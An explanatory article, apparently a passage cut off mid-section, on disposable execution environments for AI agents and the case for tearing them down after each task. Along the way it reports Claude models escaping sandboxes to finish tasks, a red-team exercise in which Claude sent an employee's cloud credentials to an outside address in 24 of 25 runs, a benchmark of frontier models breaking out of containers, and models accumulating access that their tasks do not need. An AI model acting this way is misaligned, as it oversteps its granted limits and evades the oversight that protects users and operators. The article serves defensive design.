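# Ephemeral execution environments for AI agents and teardown by default

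## How a disposable environment for an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests a shell command, a web page or an API call, receives the result as text, and makes another request, until it finishes or runs out of budget. The commands run on a real or virtual machine, which is the agent's execution environment.

An ephemeral execution environment exists for a single task. The operator's software creates it when the task starts and tears it down when the task ends, stopping every process in it and deleting its memory and disk. Under teardown by default, this happens at the end of every task unless someone has approved an exception.

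Disposable machines of this kind are now common. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and the sandbox provider E2B run each agent task in its own small virtual machine (Wu, Liao and Gu, *Tide*, 2026). AI developers also use thousands of them in training, where a model attempts the same kind of task repeatedly. The reasons for discarding them are mostly practical. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues point out in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that leftovers from one attempt can contaminate the next and distort the score. Deleting a machine also ends the cost of running it.

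### Where the parts of an agent run

An agent's work is spread across four systems. The model service is the set of computers that run the language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that assembles the text the model will read (the context), calls the model service, and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The execution environment holds the files the agent works on and runs its commands. External services are everything else the agent can reach over a network, such as the company's mail server, a shared drive, a code host, a cloud account, or the open web.

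In one turn of the loop, the harness sends the task and the history so far to the model service. The model returns a request, such as to run a script. The harness passes the script to the execution environment, which runs it and returns the output. The script may also change an external service, for example by uploading a file to it. The harness then adds the output to the history and calls the model again.

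The harness can sit inside the execution environment or outside it, and companies have changed their minds about which is better. On the platforms that Wu and colleagues study, the harness shares a virtual machine with the files and the tool processes, and only the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started its hosted agent service with everything but the model in one container. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problems this caused. When a container failed, the whole session was lost. To find out why, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data. Code that Claude had written ran next to the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into something the agent read only had to persuade it to look for the credentials in its own container.

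Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, and a new container can be built from a standard recipe. A separate, append-only session log records everything that happened. The log survives the loss of the container or the harness, so after a crash a new harness can read it and continue from the last event.

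*Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's guide to its agent toolkit, recommends much the same division. The harness keeps approvals, audit logs, billing and recovery state on trusted machines, while the sandbox (the usual term for an isolated execution environment) gets files, commands and narrow credentials. OpenAI considers running the harness inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes.

*Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a third arrangement, in which Anthropic hosts the model and the agent loop, and the customer's AWS account hosts the machine. When a session starts, Anthropic notifies a small launcher program in that account. The launcher checks the signature on the notice and starts one virtual machine for the session. Software on that machine runs the tool calls and sends the results back to Anthropic.

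Teardown deletes the execution environment and everything in it. If the harness runs there, it is deleted too, along with any history it has not saved elsewhere. The model service is unaffected because the model was never on the machine. A session log stored outside the environment survives, which is why it is kept there. External services keep every change the agent made in them.

### One life cycle, step by step

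*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) documents the complete cycle of a disposable environment. Its system, MAPTA, looks for security holes in web applications and proves each one by carrying out the attack. A coordinator agent plans, one or more "sandbox agents" run commands, and a validation agent tests each candidate attack by repeating it. This work accumulates sensitive material, such as login cookies and working exploits, that should not be left behind, so it suits a disposable machine. The cycle has six steps, and some of the details come from other operators' designs.

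1. Start from a clean image. An image is a fixed template of a disk, with an operating system and common software already on it. MAPTA creates a new Docker container, running Ubuntu, for every job. OpenAI's toolkit adds a manifest, a list of the files, code repositories, storage and settings that a fresh workspace should contain. The operator also decides at this point about egress, the network traffic that may leave the environment. AWS allows its machines onto the public internet by default, and a customer who wants restrictions has to attach them at launch.

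2. Inject credentials limited to the task. MAPTA's containers receive only the credentials and configuration that the job needs. Anthropic goes further and keeps the tokens where the agent's code cannot reach them: a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the call on the agent's behalf. In the AWS deployment the launcher passes along only a reference to a stored key, and the machine reads the key at run time under short-term permissions.

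3. Run. All of MAPTA's agents on one job share one container, so cookies, word lists and compiled helper programs stay available from step to step. Within the job, then, state accumulates freely. The job stops when the validation agent confirms an exploit or when it hits a cap on time, money or tool calls. A cap of some kind matters for teardown, because an agent that never finishes never reaches the end of its task. AWS sets a hard ceiling of eight hours.

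4. Export the results. MAPTA keeps evidence and minimal logs, and nothing else. OpenAI advises developers to review files before they move them out of the sandbox, above all when the agent has been able to read private documents. A named and approved exit like this is a declared channel, and its design turns out to be harder than it looks.

5. Revoke the credentials. MAPTA purges the job's secrets. Purging and revoking differ, though people often run the two together. A purge deletes the copy on the machine; revocation happens at the service that issued the key, and makes every copy useless. If a key has leaked during the run, only revocation or expiry helps.

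6. Delete. MAPTA stops and removes the container on failure as well as on success. Clean-up that runs only after a successful job would leave behind exactly the machines on which something went wrong.

Export has to come before deletion because the environment may hold the only copy of the work. Revoking access before deletion prevents a process that hangs during shutdown from using that access.

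Suspending a machine is easy to confuse with deleting it, because a suspended machine looks switched off. AWS lets customers suspend an idle machine, which preserves its memory and disk and stops most of the cost, and resume it when somebody comes back. OpenAI's toolkit can also preserve a workspace by saving a snapshot, a stored copy from which a later run can start. For machines that serve one session each, AWS tells customers to set the suspended period to zero and disable automatic resumption, so that a machine left idle is terminated.

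David and Gervais chose a task that suits the design very well, because everything of value at the end of a security test fits into a proof and a short log. But MAPTA's coordinator can also read mailboxes and send alerts and summaries to Slack, the workplace chat service. Those messages stay on Slack's servers after the container is removed.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The environment must be isolated while it exists, and three competing technologies can do this. They differ in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and network access for every program on the machine.

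A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, but these processes still call the host's kernel directly. Containers from different customers on one server share that kernel. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on faster start-up for virtual machines, explains that a flaw in the kernel can therefore compromise every customer on the server.

gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel in between. The gVisor developers move the functions that the host's kernel would normally provide into a separate program, one for each sandbox, which runs with the privileges of an ordinary application. Somebody who breaks out of the container lands in that program and not in the host, as the documentation of Agent Sandbox, a project from the Kubernetes community, puts it. gVisor needs no hardware support for virtualisation. It does have to imitate Linux, however,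 and the imitation covers most system calls, not all of them.

A microVM is a minimal virtual machine that runs its own guest kernel on simulated hardware and connects to the host only through a small, stable interface. Firecracker, which AWS uses, and Kata Containers are the common implementations. Wu and colleagues say agent platforms prefer microVMs to containers because each host serves many customers, and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary to keep them safe from one another. The drawback is that each guest holds its memory for as long as its task lasts.

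Large operators mix these isolation mechanisms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes disposable training environments that at first used only gVisor. Some of the workloads later moved to Kata microVMs, which behave more like real Linux. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, built several isolation mechanisms into one platform because, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), no single kind of sandbox efficiently serves short scripts, whole code repositories and Android environments.

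Using a fresh machine for every task is tolerable only if the machine starts quickly enough. Published start-up times differ by more than a factor of a hundred, largely because each source measures something different. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) times runc, the small program that launches a Linux container. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) times the full Docker start on cloud disks. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compares runc with Kata directly, but on Arm's confidential-computing hardware, so its absolute values may not carry over to an ordinary server. The only side-by-side figure for gVisor comes from *microvm vs gvisor*, on the blog of Northflank, a vendor that sells both.

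| Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Container, runc only | about 52–65 ms | *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* |
| Container through Docker, solid-state disk | 568 ms | *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* |
| Container through Docker, hard disk | 1,157 ms | *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* |
| gVisor sandbox | "milliseconds" | Northflank |
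| MicroVM, boot | about 125–300 ms | Northflank |
| MicroVM, from a snapshot | under a second to single-digit seconds | AWS |
| Container, runc, Arm research setting | 1.0 s | *Shielded but Lightweight* |
| MicroVM, Kata, Arm research setting | 6.7 s | *Shielded but Lightweight* |

Isolating the environment often takes much less time than filling it with software. Creating the separate views that define a Linux container accounted for only 8–10 ms of the Docker figures. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image that was not yet on the host and that included three Python packages for data work. The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages.

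Snapshots cut this down a great deal. Sivaraman and colleagues also saved the memory of a container after it had loaded a package, and restored it in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Across 50 snapshots they found that the time to restore follows a straight line,

restore time ≈ 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (size of the snapshot in MB),

so a 100 MB snapshot needs roughly 0.63 seconds. The snapshot here serves as a clean template that an operator prepared in advance. It carries nothing over from an earlier task, and the container that grows out of it still goes to the bin after one run. No template covers everything, however. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that the same researchers examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step only after it had seen the result of the last.

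Graviet and colleagues ran identical work on four kinds of infrastructure and found that the slowest cold start took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. Hosted sandboxes started fastest and full cloud virtual machines slowest. All of the named researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so the ranking deserves some caution. When the work included fetching a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the slowest option took only about 1.9 times as long as the fastest. This finding is easier to believe because it runs against Daytona's commercial interest. It also means that for all but very short tasks, the choice of isolation method can depend more on security than on speed.

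Teardown deletes only what stayed inside the environment, so it depends on effective isolation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), which presents the SandboxEscapeBench test suite, reports that frontier models reliably break out of containers with common misconfigurations.

### One minute after teardown

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for the weekly sales report. The agent gets a fresh microVM and a credential for the company's cloud account, shared drive and mail. It writes a Python script that pulls the week's orders and adds them up, and installs two packages the script needs for spreadsheets and charts. Because the order data are large, the agent creates a storage bucket in the cloud account to hold them. It saves the finished report to the shared drive and emails one of the manager's colleagues to announce it. When the task ends, the harness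 tears down the microVM.

A minute later, the script file and the packages are gone. So are the scratch files, any process that was still running, and the machine's own copy of the credential. The following things still exist:

- the storage bucket, with the order data in it, its access settings, and a charge on the monthly bill
- the report on the shared drive
- the email, in the colleague's inbox and probably in a sent folder too
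- the credential itself, if nobody revoked it and it has not yet expired
- the session log, if the harness keeps it outside the microVM
- the clean image, ready for next week's run

The log probably contains the full text of the script, because the agent wrote the file through a tool call and the harness recorded the call. So a readable copy of the deleted program survives, although nothing will run it. The bucket, the report and the email are external effects, changes that the agent made in systems outside its environment, and teardown does not undo them. Next Monday another microVM starts from the clean image. Unless someone gives the agent last week's script or tells it about the bucket, it will write a new script and may well create a second bucket.

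Every command served the task, and the machine disappeared on schedule. But suppose the company also has a rule that its agents must not persist unsupervised beyond their task. Someone has to decide whether the bucket, the live credential, or the file the manager asked for on the shared drive breaks that rule. They can't settle any of these cases until the company defines "persist", which is why disposable environments matter for more than good housekeeping.

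Persistence here means that state, access or running code remains after the task has ended, not that a model perseveres with a hard problem. Persistence is unsupervised when nobody responsible for the agent has approved it or is watching it.

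## The case for destroying the environment by default

A company that forbids unsupervised persistence has to examine everything an agent leaves behind and decide whether it breaks the rule. If the company destroys each environment by default, it only has to decide about the things somebody has asked to keep.

Four arguments support destroying the environment by default. Deletion requires no judgement of the agent's motives, removes state that nobody knew about, limits how long a compromise lasts, and puts the burden on whoever wants something kept. Most of this reasoning is older than AI agents. Operating-system researchers, telephone engineers and server administrators each worked out part of it for their own purposes, and not all of it applies to agents.

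### Deletion needs no judgement of motives

Teardown kills any process an agent leaves running on its machine, whatever the cause. The process may be a test server that the agent failed to stop. The agent may also have started it because of instructions on a web page, or because the model was pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. An investigator would need the logs and a lot of time to tell these cases apart, and might still fail.

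Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the general argument that limits on an agent's environment hold against all the risks it covers, which are misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. Training, instructions and classifiers only change what a model tends to do. Anthropic reports that the classifier which approves commands in Claude Code, its coding agent, catches about 83% of overeager actions. On an outside benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These defences stop most failures, but an operator who runs thousands of tasks will still see some.

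An agent can do harm without a bad motive, so motive is a poor guide to risk. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox simply to complete their task. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

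However, teardown would not have stopped it, because the credentials had left the environment before the task ended. Anthropic's argument supports boundaries in general. Deletion is one such boundary and works regardless of motive, but it takes effect only at the end of the task and removes only what is still in the environment.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) made a similar argument. It considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted a method that could confine any program, so the customer could not rely on knowing what the program did. The first requirement is that "a confined program must be memoryless", meaning it can't keep information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect the customer's data and hand it over the next time its owner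 called it.

Lampson holds that a confined program must be memoryless, but most of his note deals with the leaks that remain even then. The program can write data to a temporary file, which its owner reads before the system destroys it. It can encode data in the bill that its owner receives. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, while another program measures the changes in speed. Banning the program from calling any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson considers this quite impractical. His concern is also secrecy, and he does not object to a program merely surviving. The note therefore supports teardown as a necessary part of confinement, but not as a sufficient one.

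### Deletion removes state nobody knew about

A clean-up script can stop processes, delete scratch files and uninstall packages, but it removes only what its author thought of. Cleaning a machine can therefore leave behind changes that destroying it would remove.

Server administrators call this problem configuration drift, the build-up of ad hoc changes that nobody records. The usual remedy is a tool such as Puppet or Chef, which compares a server with a written description and corrects the differences. Martin Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012) points out that these tools can find differences only in the areas the description covers. Fowler therefore recommends destroying servers at regular intervals and rebuilding them from scratch.

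According to *Configuration Synchronization*, a companion article on Fowler's site, most of a server lies outside automated management. This generally does no harm, but the longer a server stays up, the further it may drift from neighbouring servers. *Immutable Server*, another companion article on the site, claims that rebuilding from the base image resets every element of a server to a known state. It also describes a stricter practice in which administrators never modify a server after deployment and only replace it. Agent environments can't be immutable in that sense because the agent needs to change things to work, so they are phoenix servers with very short lives.

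Agents make the problem worse. A person who edits a server by hand may remember the changes, but an agent can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon and install software it had not planned to use, leaving nobody with a clear idea of what is on the disk.

Some leftover files also act as instructions. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in a memory file, a mounted workspace or the state directory of a long-running agent is loaded again each time the agent starts. Such a file can be easy to overlook. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that could make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct one, Claude Code started up and ran a command defined in a settings file inside a copied code repository. A clean-up that looked only for running processes would have missed that file. Deleting the disk removes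 it, but copying the same repository again brings it back.

Fowler was worried about accidents and unrepeatable set-ups, but his argument also applies well to intruders, because a rebuild removes a hidden edit as reliably as a forgotten one. Provided that the image is clean, this argument needs the fewest qualifications of the four.

### A short life limits how long a compromise lasts

An attacker who gets control of an environment without being noticed may have weeks to use it if the machine runs for a month. Destroying the machine after two hours limits that time to two hours.

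A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let r be the rate at which compromises arrive, per hour, and let T be the life of the environment in hours. Assume that the environment starts clean, that r stays constant, and that a compromise lasts until teardown. The probability that one has happened by time t is then

1 − e^(−rt).

Adding this up over the whole life, from 0 to T, gives the expected number of compromised hours:

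T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Dividing by T gives the expected share of its life that the environment spends compromised:

exposure = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

Take an invented rate of r = 0.01, or one compromise per hundred hours on average.

| Life of the environment | Expected share of life compromised |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | about 1% |
| 8 hours | about 4% |
| 24 hours | about 11% |
| 1 week (168 hours) | about 52% |
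| 30 days (720 hours) | about 86% |

When rT is small, the exposure is close to rT/2, so halving the life of the environment halves the exposure. The value of r is unknown and surely varies between deployments, but a shorter life reduces the exposure whatever r is.

The result assumes that every restart is clean, which is false if the image, or anything else the new machine loads, carries the compromise over. It also assumes that the risk of compromise grows with the hours a machine runs. But an agent attacked through a web page is at risk when it reads the page, not while its machine sits idle. For such attacks, the number of tasks matters more than the number of hours, so the table overstates the danger of a long-lived but mostly idle machine.

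Replacing machines frequently reduces the total time an attacker has access, but it increases the number of successful break-ins. Over 30 days in this model, a single long-lived machine is compromised at most once, and the attacker controls it for an expected 620 hours. A chain of 360 two-hour machines is compromised about seven times, for about an hour each time, so total exposure is only about seven hours. The short-lived machines are much safer if the attacker needs time, for instance to mine cryptocurrency or to wait for a valuable file to appear. They are less safe if the attacker wants one password and can copy it in a second, since there are now about seven chances to get it.

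Scheduled restarts were used earlier in telecommunications, to solve a different problem. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) defines the technique as gracefully stopping an application and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. The researchers worked at the American telephone company AT&T, and one of their applications was a system that collected billing data. A patent, *Apparatus and methods for software rejuvenation*, states that the longer an application runs, the more likely it is to fail. Restarting it during a quiet hour makes a crash at a busy time less likely.

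Software rejuvenation assumes that a process becomes less reliable as it ages, so a restart prevents failures. In the exposure model, a fresh machine is as easy to break into as an old one, so a restart only ends an existing intruder's access. Rejuvenation is therefore a weaker precedent for teardown than it seems. It is also meant to keep a service available, and for long computations Huang and colleagues deliberately preserve work by restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

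Their more useful contribution here was to assign a cost to restarting and derive the threshold conditions under which it is worthwhile. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extended the result to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. Neither model includes an opponent who responds to the schedule.

### How often to reset against an attacker who responds

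van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, supply the opponent. FlipIt is a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a virtual machine. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, and every move has a cost. Moves are stealthy: a player discovers who held the resource only by moving. For the defender of a virtual machine, a move is a rebuild from a clean image. For the attacker it is a break-in.

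Each player's benefit is

(share of time in control) − (cost per move) × (moves per hour).

Costs are measured in hours of control, so a move that costs 10 is worth making only if it brings more than ten hours of control. The defender's cost per move is k₀ and the attacker's is k₁. The exposure formula describes a special case of this game. Van Dijk and colleagues prove it for a defender who moves at random and an attacker who moves at regular intervals. Since the game is symmetric, swapping the roles gives the expression above.

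In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, and neither can observe the other's timing. There is an equilibrium, a pair of rates from which neither player gains by departing alone:

- If a reset costs less than an attack, the defender resets once every 2k₁ hours and the attacker moves once every 2k₁²/k₀ hours.
- If they cost the same, both move once every 2k₀ hours.
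- If a reset costs more, the defender resets once every 2k₀²/k₁ hours and the attacker moves once every 2k₀ hours.

With an invented attack cost of 10 hours, this works out as follows.

| Cost of a reset | Defender resets every | Attacker moves every | Attacker's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 20 hours | 2,000 hours | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | 20 hours | 200 hours | 5% |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 50% |
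| 20 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours | 75% |

When a reset costs more than an attack, lowering its cost leads the defender to reset more often, as the last two rows show. Once a reset costs less than an attack, the defender's best rate depends only on the attacker's cost, so it stays at one reset every 20 hours even if resets cost less still. As the cost of a reset keeps falling, the attacker attacks less and less, discouraged by how little it costs the defender to respond.

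A defender who resets slightly more often than once every 2k₁ hours can drive this attacker out, because the attacker then holds the machine for less than k₁ hours on average between resets, too little to justify the break-in. Announcing the policy can help. van Dijk and colleagues show that if the attacker knows the defender's rate in advance, deterrence remains the defender's best choice even when a reset takes up to nearly twice the resources of an attack.

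The defender can safely announce how often it resets the machine, but not the exact times. An attacker who learns a fixed timetable will strike immediately after each reset and hold the machine nearly all the time. The defender must then reset more often than once every k₁ hours, twice as often as before, to make attacking unprofitable. Alternatively, the defender can reset at random intervals. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. With an average gap of k₁ hours, the attacker does best not to attack, and this average is the defender's best choice among exponential distributions as long as a reset costs less than about 85% of what an attack costs.

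*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) applies the game to practical cases, including credentials. In one example, a company has 10,000 keys. A break-in costs the attacker $10,000, and each stolen key brings in about $4 a year. An attacker who takes every key and escapes detection needs three months to recover the $10,000, so replacing the keys slightly more often than every three months makes the attack unprofitable. At $1 per replacement, the company pays about $4 per key per year to avoid an estimated annual loss of $200 on each stolen key. Although these figures are rough estimates, the example supports giving disposable environments disposable credentials, because the attacker's return depends on how long the stolen credentials stay useful.

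The defender's side of FlipIt fits AI agents very well. Both FlipIt papers single out virtualisation as a way to make resets easy. Bowers and colleagues imagined restoring a virtual machine in a couple of minutes, and agent platforms now do it in seconds or less. Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes for agents, reports more than 2.7 million software deployments a day on its platform, each in a microVM that disappears afterwards, often within seconds. If the machine holds nothing worth keeping, k₀ is close to zero.

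FlipIt's model of the attacker fits agents badly. It assumes that every move takes the attacker the same effort, k₁, but an attacker who has written one good prompt can reuse it with almost none. Anthropic's phishing exercise, which succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, illustrates how little effort a repeat takes. Randomising the reset schedule doesn't help against a planted web page, because the page takes effect whenever a fresh agent reads it. With k₁ near zero, no practical rate of resets will drive the attacker out. Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to make moves harder for the attacker as well as easier for themselves, for instance by splitting a secret across several servers so that an intruder has to break into all of them. For agents, that means fixing the hole that let the attack in, and limiting egress and credentials so that a successful attack gains little. Frequent teardown makes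 these measures more effective but can't replace them.

FlipIt also doesn't cover a thief who needs access for only a second. Van Dijk and colleagues model an attacker who wants lasting control, and they explicitly distinguish this goal from a one-time mission.

### Whoever wants something kept has to ask

On an ordinary machine, leftovers such as processes and logins survive unless somebody notices and removes them, whereas teardown by default removes them unless somebody asks to keep them. People will forget things under either rule, but mistakes are easier to notice under teardown, because the owner of something useful that was destroyed will complain, probably the same day, while nobody has a reason to complain about a forgotten process or login that survives.

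Lampson similarly noted that customers have the results as evidence when a program gives them wrong answers, but generally have no sign when it leaks their confidential data. An operator who has to choose between two kinds of mistake should therefore prefer the kind that people will notice and report.

A request is also easier to review than a disk because it names one thing, and the person making it can explain what that thing is for. Lampson proposed a strict version of this in his principle of masking, under which the caller determines everything that a confined program puts into its outgoing channels, including the bill. He compared the bill to a purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount, and the vendor can turn the job down. A declared channel applies the same idea to an agent's environment when the operator, not the agent, decides what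 may leave and in what form.

This argument is more vulnerable to ordinary human behaviour than the other three, because requiring people to ask for exceptions works only while exceptions are rare. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. If every task ends with a request to keep something, the approver will soon grant the requests without much thought, and teardown will be the default in name only.

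It is uncertain whether exceptions to teardown can stay rare. Anthropic cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, so a firm boundary can reduce the decisions people have to make. But those decisions were about actions during a task, not about what should outlive it. There is also commercial demand for persistence. Vercel advertises its sandboxes as "ephemeral by design" but includes snapshots in the product, and it quotes a customer who praises them for turning agents into "persistent collaborators".

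### The same model returns to every fresh machine

All four arguments concern the machine, but the model runs elsewhere, so teardown doesn't change it. If training has given the model a harmful disposition, such as a tendency to gather access that its tasks don't require, that disposition will still be there when the model is connected to the next environment. Given the same task and tools, the model may well produce the same plan again without any saved notes, just as the agent with the weekly sales report would write its script again.

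Some earlier proposals in AI safety limited the AI system itself. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considered resets as a precaution for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued for AI services that perform bounded tasks with bounded resources, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Today's language models already meet part of the first proposal, because a model with fixed weights starts each session with no memory of the last one unless the harness supplies some. Most of what can build up from one task to the next is outside the model, in files, installed tools, credentials and changes to other systems.

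The best reply to the objection is that the disposition comes back without the access the model had gathered. Suppose a model has spent one session finding a second password, mapping the internal network and learning which commands set off an alarm. If all of this existed only in the environment and the session's context, the model has to do it again in the next session. Credentials can also be limited to one session. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights for a single session, and Anthropic notes that this token can be revoked without affecting the user's own.

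When a model has to start again, a monitor also gets another chance to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. A model that takes the dangerous early steps once and keeps what it gained has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If it has to repeat those steps in 20 sessions, its chance of going unnoticed in all of them falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Assuming independence overstates the benefit, since a monitor that can't recognise a technique will probably miss it every time.

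Teardown protects only against harm that takes longer than one task to prepare, and more harm will fit within a single task as models become faster and operators give them longer assignments. It also removes only the access that the model gathered inside the environment, so a password saved to a shared drive will still be there when the next machine starts.

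## The case for environments that last, and what disposability costs

Destroying a machine also destroys things its owner would have liked to keep, such as installed packages, a compiled project, a half-finished change or a running test server. An agent that returns to the same work the next day will need most of them.

In *Code And Let Live*, a post on the hosting company Fly.io's blog, Kurt Mackey declares that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" and that agents want computers instead, meaning machines with durable storage that aren't necessarily deleted when a job is done. The post also announces Fly.io's version, the Sprite, a Linux machine that is ready in a second or two, starts with 100 GB of disk, sleeps when idle, and lasts until its owner deletes it. Mackey admits to selling something and adds that this doesn't make the argument wrong. That is fair, but the commercial interest is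 a good reason to look for numbers from other sources.

Mackey has several complaints about disposable machines. An agent has to rebuild its development environment for every new code change, which human developers don't do when they start a new branch. The agent can't rely on its files persisting, so people set up storage buckets and databases for it outside the sandbox. Providers limit how long sandboxes can run, and some jobs need longer. Agents also carry state between runs in "plan files", which look like prose but which Mackey regards as badly encoded databases.

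Larger companies sell much the same thing. Cloudflare gives each sandbox a name, and a request for that name starts the sandbox or wakes it up. Cloudflare compares the agent to a developer who closes a laptop while waiting for a code review, then reopens it and continues. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* offers agents "persistent, isolated workspaces that survive across task boundaries", which teardown by default rules out. Microsoft saves memory and disk when a sandbox stops and charges nothing for compute until it resumes. On the same page, Microsoft also advertises sandboxes that customers can boot, use and discard within seconds, so it evidently expects both kinds of customer.

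Anthropic runs both disposable and lasting environments and compares them. Code execution on claude.ai uses a fresh container for each session. Anthropic considers both its blast radius (the most damage a failure could do) and the ceiling on what Claude can do there to be minimal. Claude Code can damage the user's local workspace, and Claude Cowork can damage the folder the user has mounted, but both can do far more for the user.

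Anthropic attributes the low ceiling on useful work to the container's lack of a persistent workspace and of access to the user's files. It is unclear how much teardown contributes, because an operator could mount the right folder in a disposable machine, which would raise the ceiling considerably, and still destroy the machine when the session ends. Anthropic gives no figures for the useful work lost.

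The complaint about disposable environments combines four problems: rebuilding the environment, losing working state during a long task, losing what the agent learned in earlier tasks, and paying for machines that sit idle or restart. Some are much larger than others, and each has its own remedy.

### Rebuilding the environment

*AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents manage changing workloads, includes timings for 1,750 trials. Setting up the environment took a median of 201 seconds, and the agent then worked for a median of 2,403 seconds, or 40 minutes. Set-up added about a twelfth to the agent's working time in a typical trial, although the slowest set-up took 18 minutes.

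*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports much higher overhead. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of end-to-end time, about as much as the model's reasoning (40–45%). Set-up takes a roughly fixed amount of time, so its share depends heavily on the length of the task. Eight minutes of installation hardly matters for a six-hour job but is far too long for a two-minute fix.

Suppose an agent handles 40 short tasks a day, and each one begins with 8 minutes of installing and compiling. Set-up then takes

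40 × 8 minutes = 320 minutes a day.

If the operator restores a ready-made snapshot in 5 seconds instead, it takes

40 × 5 seconds = 200 seconds, or under 4 minutes.

Somebody has to keep the snapshot up to date. One 8-minute rebuild every night brings the daily total to less than 12 minutes. These figures are invented, but replacing the 8 minutes with the AOS-Bench median would still give a daily total of 134 minutes without snapshots.

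This saving doesn't require keeping the agent's used machine, since the snapshot comes from a clean build. Mackey objects that the industry is spending tens of millions of dollars on this remedy when it could simply keep the machines.

The hard part is choosing which packages go into the snapshot. Sivaraman and colleagues calculated that matching every request exactly would take 1,306 snapshots and 351 GB of storage to cover 90% of one set of 9,325 requests. Their system, Readie, keeps a smaller set of shared snapshots and minimises

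start-up time = time to restore the snapshot + time to import whatever it lacks.

A poorly matched snapshot slows startup. In one example, a snapshot without PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, restores in 0.44 seconds, but importing PyTorch then takes another 14.8 seconds. With well-chosen snapshots, Readie started 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches with the same storage, and shortened total run time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

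Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRENV-X*, reduce the cost by keeping part of the old sandbox. A good deal of a container's start-up time goes into the isolation around the program. Creating a separate network environment takes from 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds, depending on load, and the file system and resource limits can each add several hundred milliseconds. Their system, TrEnv-X, reuses these parts:

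1. When a job ends, TrEnv-X kills its processes, cleans the sandbox and puts it into a pool.
2. When another job arrives, TrEnv-X takes a sandbox from the pool and gives it a new file layer and new resource limits.
3. It then attaches a memory template, a read-only image of the new job's program already loaded, which many sandboxes can share.
4. If the job changes a page of that memory, it gets a private copy of the page.

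The switch typically takes less than 10 milliseconds for containers. Huang, Ma and colleagues adapted the design to microVMs and tested it with six agents, including one that plays blackjack and one that fixes bugs. Start-up took 35–49% less time than on E2B, and peak memory fell by 10–61%.

TrEnv-X doesn't quite practise teardown, because it cleans the sandbox instead of destroying it, and cleaning can miss things. But each job gets its own files and memory, and what carries over is mostly the sandbox around them. The researchers judge that the network environment can be reused without leaking data from the earlier job. TrEnv-X also lets agents share browser processes, which an operator who wants nothing to pass between tasks should examine carefully.

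### Losing working state in a long task

A template can reproduce set-up, which is the same every time, but not the state an agent builds up over several hours, such as edited files, a loaded index, or a debugger paused at the right line. If the machine disappears mid-task, the agent has to recreate all of it.

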